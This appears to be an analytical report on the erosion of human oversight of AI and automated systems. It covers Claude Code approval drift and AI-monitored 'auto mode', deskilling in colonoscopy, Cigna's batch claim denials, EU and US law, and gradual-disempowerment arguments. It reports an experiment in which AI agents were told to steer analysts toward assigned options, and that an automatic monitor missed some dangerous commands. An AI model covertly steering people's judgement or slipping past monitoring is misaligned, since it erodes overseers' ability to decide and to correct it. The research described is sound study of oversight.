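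Doctors trained to use AI were still vulnerable to wrong advice from a language model. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, and asked them to diagnose each one. One group could consult correct advice from ChatGPT on every case, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%.

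Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports the most recent experiment, in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they had to decide whether a fictional advice programme for farms worked. This involved four judgement calls about method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers told each agent to favour one option, picked at random, and to argue for it without misrepresenting the data.

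The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its advice had no effect. Those who had stated a preference before the agent presented its arguments switched 60% of the time when it recommended a different option and 6% when it recommended the same one. Afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% credited them to the AI. About half of those who answered a closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Asking reviewers whether they still think for themselves could therefore give an employer a misleading answer.

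Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases, which shows a loss of independence but not of accuracy, because every option was defensible. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* argues that an analyst can accept a good argument without giving up their autonomy. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative, and the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* adds that the trial covered a single task with agents set up to push an option, which ordinary agents may do less often.

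TecnoAndroid also describes a larger study from July 2026, with 3,132 people in five experiments, where the AI's advice was always wrong. Participants answered hard questions and had the option to say that they didn't know. With the AI's advice, they chose that option much less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

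### More output for each reviewer

Managers usually see the same record as reviewers, which shows a working system and few errors. If a team approves 200 cases a day without a complaint, 400 looks like a reasonable target. Reviewers then have half as long for each case, and it may take months for anyone to notice the errors they miss.

Direct evidence for this step is thinner than for the others. Australia's Robodebt scheme had targets that rewarded volume, but its managers wanted volume from the start. Anthropic's study of its own staff, as summarised by Inc. Russia, shows how the amount of work to review can grow without anyone setting a target. In March 2026 the company's AI agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time, and by August they worked six times as many. Even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

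### Users who turn approval off

Claude Code users who no longer read the commands they approve can change the settings so that commands are approved automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic figures from early 2026 showing that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them used it in over 40%.

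This evidence of gradual relaxation is unusually direct, but it comes from the vendor and mainly covers software work, where people can often undo mistakes. It may also overstate how much individuals changed, because people who dislike supervising every step may be more likely to use the product 750 times.

Later figures from Anthropic show that users had also weakened the check in other ways. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

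Anthropic interprets the early 2026 data to mean that experienced users interrupt the agent instead of approving each step. New users interrupted in about 5% of steps and experienced users in about 9%. This interpretation is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. But only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Others happened because the agent was slow or stuck, or because the user already had enough help. If experienced users had similar reasons, they supplied context or corrections in about 3% of steps. The data don't show how many harmful steps they failed to notice.

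Users still review some things carefully. They approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. Reviewing plans is a better use of their attention, because each plan covers many commands and is more likely to need changing. But a user who approves a sound plan could still miss a dangerous command while the agent carries out the plan.

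Anthropic then removed manual approval as the default on most individual and team plans. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on those plans began in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen otherwise. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Drift contributed to this one-step change, because the company justified it partly by the weakness it had measured in human approval, including the 97% approval rate and the 13.6% of dangerous commands that testers refused. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, and reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

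### Mitchell's remedies

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an AI agent wears down the attention and judgement it requires. The agent produces text, plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and users also have their own work to do, so they rely on shortcuts. For example, experienced programmers may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

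The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, though it does not demonstrate one in a working system. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries over ones that reveal a problem, and later reviewers would find errors even harder to spot.

It groups its remedies into six kinds, and the evidence for them varies.

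| Remedy | Example | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions |
| Better choice of decisions | The agent submits related actions as one batch, after automatic checks | Research on agents, and an online guide by an unidentified author |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Planted errors, and tracking of review times | Airport baggage screening and clinicians' responses to repeated alerts |
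| Training | Regular work without AI | Research on how AI affects workers' skills |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Research on rest and attention, and rest rules for US flight crews |
| Design of the job | No volume targets, and no reviewers who gain from approval | Mainly a framework for effective oversight |

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often if they had to think before accepting it, for example by making their own decision first. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that competes for users has a reason to leave those designs out.

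Planting errors is probably the most useful way to detect drift. Airport scanners already insert images of fictional weapons into some X-rays of passengers' bags, and supervisors can see how many each screener catches. Hospitals and banks could do the same, and give reviewers a break or retraining when their scores fall. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes. Staff might also learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

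Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of work, and the paper does not test the remedies together. It also responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that users judge the results a search engine returns, but must authorise an agent's actions while the work is still going on. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Users already seem to be adapting in part, by reviewing plans more carefully than commands.

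### When human review makes results worse

The remedies assume that a more attentive reviewer improves the outcome. Some researchers question this, because a reviewer can also overrule a system that was right. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 20 of those errors reduces the total number of errors only if they overrule fewer than 20 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 2%. The reviewer has to be more selective when the system is more accurate. If it gets only ten wrong and the reviewer corrects four, they can overrule no more than three of the 990 correct decisions and still reduce the total.

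*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians apparently ignored much of its good advice, the opposite of automation bias.

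The Claude Code test supports the same conclusion. The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have blocked 943. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

This is a good reason to drop a review that catches almost nothing, but counting errors without weighing their severity can undervalue a review that catches a few serious ones. If a dermatologist wrongly overturns a discharge proposed by DERM, the patient probably has an extra appointment, whereas a missed melanoma could be fatal. The argument also depends on knowing how accurate the system is on current cases, which usually means having people check at least a sample independently.

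### Article 14 and Ben Green's criticism

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that name automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

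Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had trained in using AI and still followed wrong advice. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

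These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into regulated products, so it probably covers breast-screening software. The Act excludes military systems, and its list of high-risk uses does not include share trading.

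Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, criticised this kind of law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that most people can't do what the policies expect of them. The promise of human oversight can also make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and it shifts the blame for mistakes from the officials who adopted the algorithm to the staff who have to supervise it.

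Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify using one at all and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review this case before the agency went ahead. A screening service that relied on radiologists to catch its software's mistakes would first have to measure how many they catch. Judging by the ratings in Dratsch's experiment, it would have trouble showing that this oversight works.

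## What makes a reduction hard to reverse, and where human review has come back

Deciding to bring back a human check is easier than doing it. The people who once did the checking may be out of practice or gone, and nobody may know how many errors they caught. Rivals may also have adapted to working without human checkers, and payment rates may have changed to leave out the checkers' work.

### Skill loss and the Polish colonoscopy study

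*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests whether doctors who work with AI get worse at working without it. It uses the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and doctors remove them during the examination. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

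In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their career.

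| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With the software | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which unaided doctors found adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, but these were too rare for a precise comparison.

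Something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many of the colonoscopies in the study. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

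In an earlier randomised trial, this software raised detection by about a fifth, but doctors using it in Poland found adenomas slightly less often than they had without it a few months before. That difference could be due to chance. If it was real, either the doctors had become less careful even when using the software, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. A hospital could presumably reverse that faster than a loss of ability.

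In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors might be shifting their effort to other parts of the examination, such as seeing the whole bowel wall. They thought this would be unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills needed when the software fails or misleads. They recommended that doctors regularly work with the software off, and that hospitals separately audit performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only rigorous trials could show whether the effect was real.

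A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the first and last phases did not differ significantly in either group.

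The Norwegian design is closer to a reversal, because the doctors stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone. But their trial can't rule out a fall from 28.3% to about 23% among the experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish decline. Some of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

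Two reviews from autumn 2026 reflect this uncertainty. *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study, while *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the colonoscopy findings inconsistent. In both studies the doctors still did the whole examination themselves, so neither shows what happens when people stop doing a task for years.

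Aviation offers some evidence on that. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that, after years of relying on automation, they could still fly by hand fairly well but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A supervisor who has to take over from an automated system needs that kind of thinking most.

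People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, accept this but point out that in urgent work people need the skill before they have time to relearn it. A hospital could give a dermatologist a month of practice before restoring second reads, but a Patriot crew can't practise while a missile is on its way. Margondai and colleagues call the overall evidence that people lose skills they hand to AI "convergent rather than conclusive".

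### Where later reviewers come from

Even if today's reviewers keep their skills, they eventually retire. Their replacements usually learn on routine cases, which are also the easiest to automate.

Suppose a department has 20 experienced reviewers, loses one to retirement each year, and trains one replacement a year. Software then takes over the routine cases, and the department stops training. For several years it saves money and still has plenty of experts, but after ten years it has only ten reviewers left. If it then decides to restore full review and training takes seven years, it will have three left by the time the first new reviewer qualifies. Raising salaries would bring in reviewers from elsewhere only if other departments had kept training them.

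There is little direct evidence for this obstacle, because nobody seems to have followed a profession for long enough. The evidence on trainees who use AI is mixed. In a letter published beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors looked at less of the bowel wall when they used AI. They fear that trainees will wait for the software's marks and never learn to search. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later.

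These trainees still had a patient in front of them and could learn from the software's marks. When DERM discharges someone with a harmless mole, no trainee sees the mole. Dermatologists who learn only from the suspicious cases may become good at recognising cancer but get little practice at deciding that something is safe to leave. A hospital would need that judgement if its doctors took over the decision again.

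### No record of what people would have decided

Once people stop making a decision, nobody records what they would have decided, so an organisation can lose the evidence that would justify bringing back human review.

The Polish figures show why records from before the software arrived can matter. A centre without them would have found that doctors detected adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, and concluded that the software raised detection by 2.9 points. The centres also had the earlier rate of 28.4%, which is 3.1 points higher than the rate with AI. Neither comparison is reliable because the patients changed, but without the older records nobody would have seen a reason to question the apparent improvement.

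Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this problem affects randomised trials too. If doctors in a trial use AI for half their patients and become less careful with the other half, the trial compares AI with worse care than usual and exaggerates its benefit. A hospital that uses AI for every patient has no group treated without it for comparison.

Random blind checks, like those a hospital could run on DERM's discharges, let it keep comparing the software with human reviewers and give the reviewers practice. They are easiest where a person can read the same image as the software without delaying treatment. In colonoscopy, some patients would have to be examined without AI, which may be worse for them if the software helps.

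### The cost of restoring review alone

Even a firm with skilled reviewers and good records may hesitate to restore human review if its rivals don't do the same. Suppose two brokers each charge 50 cents an order and a human check costs 20 cents. If one broker restores the check and raises its price to 70 cents, some of its customers will leave, because they see the price but not the errors the check prevents. If a regulator requires both brokers to restore it, customers have less reason to switch. The New York Stock Exchange lost most of its share of trading as orders went to faster rivals, although the rules had also changed. The market limits adopted after 2010 avoided this problem because they applied to competing firms and exchanges alike.

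Armies have no regulator above them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states put their own strength first because they can't count on anyone else to protect them. They also argue that AI-enabled weapons are increasingly essential to military strength and that voluntary pauses by industry can't stop the race. If one army requires a pilot to approve each drone's target and its enemy doesn't, the first may lose more battles, and its commanders will want to drop the requirement.

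This argument is based on how states have behaved in the past and does not measure the disadvantage of slower approval, which varies with the opponent. After the Patriot shootings of 2003, US commanders could restore approval for every shot with little disadvantage, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at defended areas. This would have been much harder during a daily bombardment.

### ACCESS and what a payment assumes

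How a service is paid for can make human review unaffordable without forbidding it. In July 2026 Medicare began ACCESS, a ten-year programme that pays organisations to manage long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. They get a recurring payment for each patient instead of a fee for each visit, and the amount depends partly on whether patients improve. About two-thirds of people on Medicare have at least one qualifying condition.

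Empirical Health's *The government wants AI doctors* claims that the payments, which it puts at $200 to $400, are too low for an organisation to serve many patients with staff alone. Empirical Health sells health technology and welcomes this. The claim is an inference from the price, and the article cites no official saying this was the aim.

The arithmetic partly supports the claim. Suppose the payment is $300 per patient a year and a doctor's time costs $200 an hour. If half the money goes on software, equipment and other staff, the remaining $150 buys 45 minutes of a doctor's time. That is enough for three short appointments or nine five-minute decisions, but not for a doctor to read blood pressure measurements every day. The payment therefore covers little clinician time, but enough for a doctor to approve every change of medicine if there are only a few each year. Nurses could review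 more for the same money.

Human review is harder to bring back once companies have built their services around Medicare's payment. Another half hour of a doctor's time per patient each year would cost $100, a third of that payment. For a million patients, Medicare would have to pay another $100 million a year or accept that some companies would leave.

Other federal programmes also assume little human review. Four days after Medicare announced ACCESS, the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot that lets selected companies use digital health devices on patients before full authorisation. According to Empirical Health, a federal research agency is also funding an AI cardiologist that could change prescriptions, with a second AI agent to supervise it. Precedents can accumulate in the same way. In eye screening, the first device to work without a specialist made it easier for later ones to enter the market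 and soon had its own billing code.

### Why return has to pass a higher threshold

These obstacles make restoring review more expensive than keeping it would have been. Suppose an organisation saves $1 million a year by removing a review. Rebuilding it later would cost $3 million for recruitment, training and new systems, or $0.6 million a year over five years.

Removing human review saves $1.0 million a year, so it pays if the extra errors cause less harm than that. Restoring it means giving up that saving and also paying $0.6 million towards rebuilding, so it pays only if the harm exceeds $1.6 million a year.

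| Added harm each year | Best choice while the review exists | Best choice after removal |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8m | Remove it | Leave it out |
| $1.3m | Keep it | Leave it out |
| $1.8m | Keep it | Restore it |

In the middle row, an organisation that knew the harm would be $1.3 million would never have removed the review, but if it learns this only afterwards, leaving the review out is cheaper than restoring it. The mistake can therefore become permanent even if everyone acts rationally. The gap between the harm that would have prevented removal and the harm that justifies restoring review narrows if the organisation plans further ahead. Over ten years, rebuilding costs $0.3 million a year and the threshold for restoring review falls to $1.3 million.

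Poor records raise the threshold further. If the organisation detects only 40% of the harm, actual harm must reach $4.0 million before recorded harm reaches $1.6 million. The threshold also rises when others bear some of the harm, so a company that pays for half the harm its errors cause would restore the review only when the total exceeded $3.2 million.

Keeping a small team of reviewers can make it much cheaper to bring full human review back. Suppose the organisation spends $0.1 million a year on a few reviewers who check a sample of cases and train others, and this cuts the cost of rebuilding from $3 million to $1 million. Removing the rest of the review then saves $0.9 million a year, and bringing it back is worth the cost once the harm exceeds $1.1 million. The team also gives the organisation a better estimate of the harm.

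### The argument that small steps add up to loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning from single organisations to society. It argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system rebelling. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, and the effects reinforce one another. For example, a company with few employees may lobby for laws that favour automation, which may make it easier to replace more people. The paper argues that this loss of control could be effectively irreversible.

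Hendrycks and colleagues likewise treat the erosion of control and the sudden escape of a dangerous system as separate ways people could lose control of AI. They say competition between states drives the erosion.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, sets out a version of the argument as four assumptions:

- People have autonomy, and nothing could compensate them for losing it.
- AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
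- People will hand over more decisions until deciding for themselves only makes things worse.
- Institutions will then come to favour AI's decisions and resist human ones.

Krook imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests, so in his version the loss would happen even if every system worked as intended. He compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't.

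An old objection to the argument from skill loss is that people adapted to earlier tools that raised similar fears. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and critics later worried about printing, calculators and search engines. Margondai and colleagues reply that each of those tools took over one limited task, whereas AI can take over judgement itself, which is their best point. They add that companies often design AI products to keep people using them, and that many of these products adapt to the user. But they accept that a tool can be new in all these ways and still leave people able to relearn the skills they have lost.

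Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, dispute the idea that competition always rewards giving up control. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and argue that poorly controlled AI is often bad for business. Knight Capital nearly went bankrupt in 45 minutes, which gave other trading firms a good reason to install limits even before regulators enforced them. This objection is strongest when the firm that removes a check also bears the losses from errors, and weaker when the harm falls on patients or civilians.

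Another objection is that reviewing fewer decisions is different from losing control of an institution. A hospital's managers can stop using DERM, and a general can ground drones that choose their own targets. These managers and commanders have reduced the say of reviewers, patients or pilots while keeping their own. Kulveit's conclusion follows only if the people at the top also become unable or unwilling to reverse such changes. Health insurance offers a test case, in which an American insurer made its doctors' reviews almost instant to save money and legislators then tried to reverse this.

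### Cigna's bulk denials

Many US states require one of a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses to pay for care on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and the news service The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, were signing such refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

The system, called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", was more than a decade old. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who became a Cigna executive, led the team that listed tests and treatments and the conditions for which Cigna would pay for each. If the diagnosis on a claim didn't match the list, software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a company doctor. A former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of 50 refusals took only ten seconds.

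According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, which would have kept more than 70 doctors busy full time for those two months. One doctor signed 121,000 refusals, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

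ProPublica's report opens with a patient whose $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay and rejected his first appeal because its records did not show an earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal. If 60,000 of the 300,000 refusals were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, Cigna would hear about only 3,000 of its mistakes. Counting only successful appeals would then give an error rate of 1% instead of 20%.

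Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from getting care. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. In court it later called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

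Muney defended PxDx as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna already had the right to refuse. He argued that everyone gains when insurers don't pay for unnecessary care. He said that before PxDx, Cigna had paid many small claims without review because reviewing them cost more than the treatment. In 2014, for example, it was paying for every test of a certain group of nerves without looking at patients' files. Staff calculated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added it.

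Before PxDx, the insurer paid those claims without review. With PxDx, it refused them without review, though a doctor approved every refusal on paper, so this was nominal review. The change still reduced human oversight in the sense that matters to patients, because the law requires a doctor's judgement to refuse a claim but not to pay one.

### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Drozd, a federal judge in California, let part of the case continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts, but allowed them to try again. He let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed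 unfairly. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that this part of the ruling depended on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that it broke the law on employee benefits and that PxDx is an "algorithm". No court has yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two plaintiffs remain and Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Even if the plaintiffs win on schedule, more than four years will have passed since they sued. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

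### California's law and its imitators

California's legislature moved faster, and its Physicians Make Decisions Act has been in force since January 2025. The law forbids insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment and applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is not an algorithm.

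Other laws vary in how much they demand of the doctor:

| Law | In force from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules for private Medicare plans | January 2024 | A suitable professional reviews medical refusals, and the plan considers the individual patient |
| Texas | September 2025 | Automated systems may not make a refusal, even in part |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the only basis for a refusal |
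| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each refusal and uses independent medical judgement |

An insurer could claim to satisfy Nebraska's wording by having a doctor click "approve" on whatever the software proposes. Arizona's and California's wording is harder to satisfy that way, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case without opening the file can't have considered the patient's history. But none of the laws sets a minimum review time, so a regulator would still have to show that a given review was too short to count.

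State insurance laws also generally don't apply when an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to run the plan. More than half of Americans with employer insurance are in such plans. The lawsuits matter for them because the claims rely partly on federal employee benefits law, which does cover these plans.

The law now clearly requires human review again, but there is very little evidence about whether insurers comply. California's regulators can inspect the software insurers use, but they don't appear to have published how long doctors now spend on refusals or how often doctors reject the software's suggestion. Cigna doesn't appear to have announced that it has stopped using PxDx.

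### What made a return possible

Cigna had never lost the ability to review claims, because it still employed doctors who had learned medicine by treating patients rather than by checking refusals. Independent reviewers could also judge what a careful doctor would have decided, as one did about the vitamin D test. Patients knew that Cigna had refused to pay because they got a letter and a bill, whereas a patient whom DERM wrongly discharges gets good news and may not suspect a mistake. Doctors also wanted the change, and the California Medical Association sponsored the state's law.

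The law also applied to an insurer's competitors in the same market, so complying did not put it at a disadvantage. Insurers did not have to rebuild a large department either. Former executives said that processing a refusal properly can cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, reviewing the 17,800 nerve tests would have cost about $3.6 million a year to save $2.4 million. An insurer that obeyed the law would spend less by paying for the tests, as Cigna had done before 2014. Patients would benefit, but much of the review the law restored would never take place, and some unnecessary tests would raise the cost of insurance for everyone.

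It also helped that Cigna measured its doctors' speed. Each month it sent them a spreadsheet of how many PxDx claims they had handled, and reporters used those figures to show how little review was taking place. Regulators could start by asking every insurer for the same figures to check whether the new laws are working.
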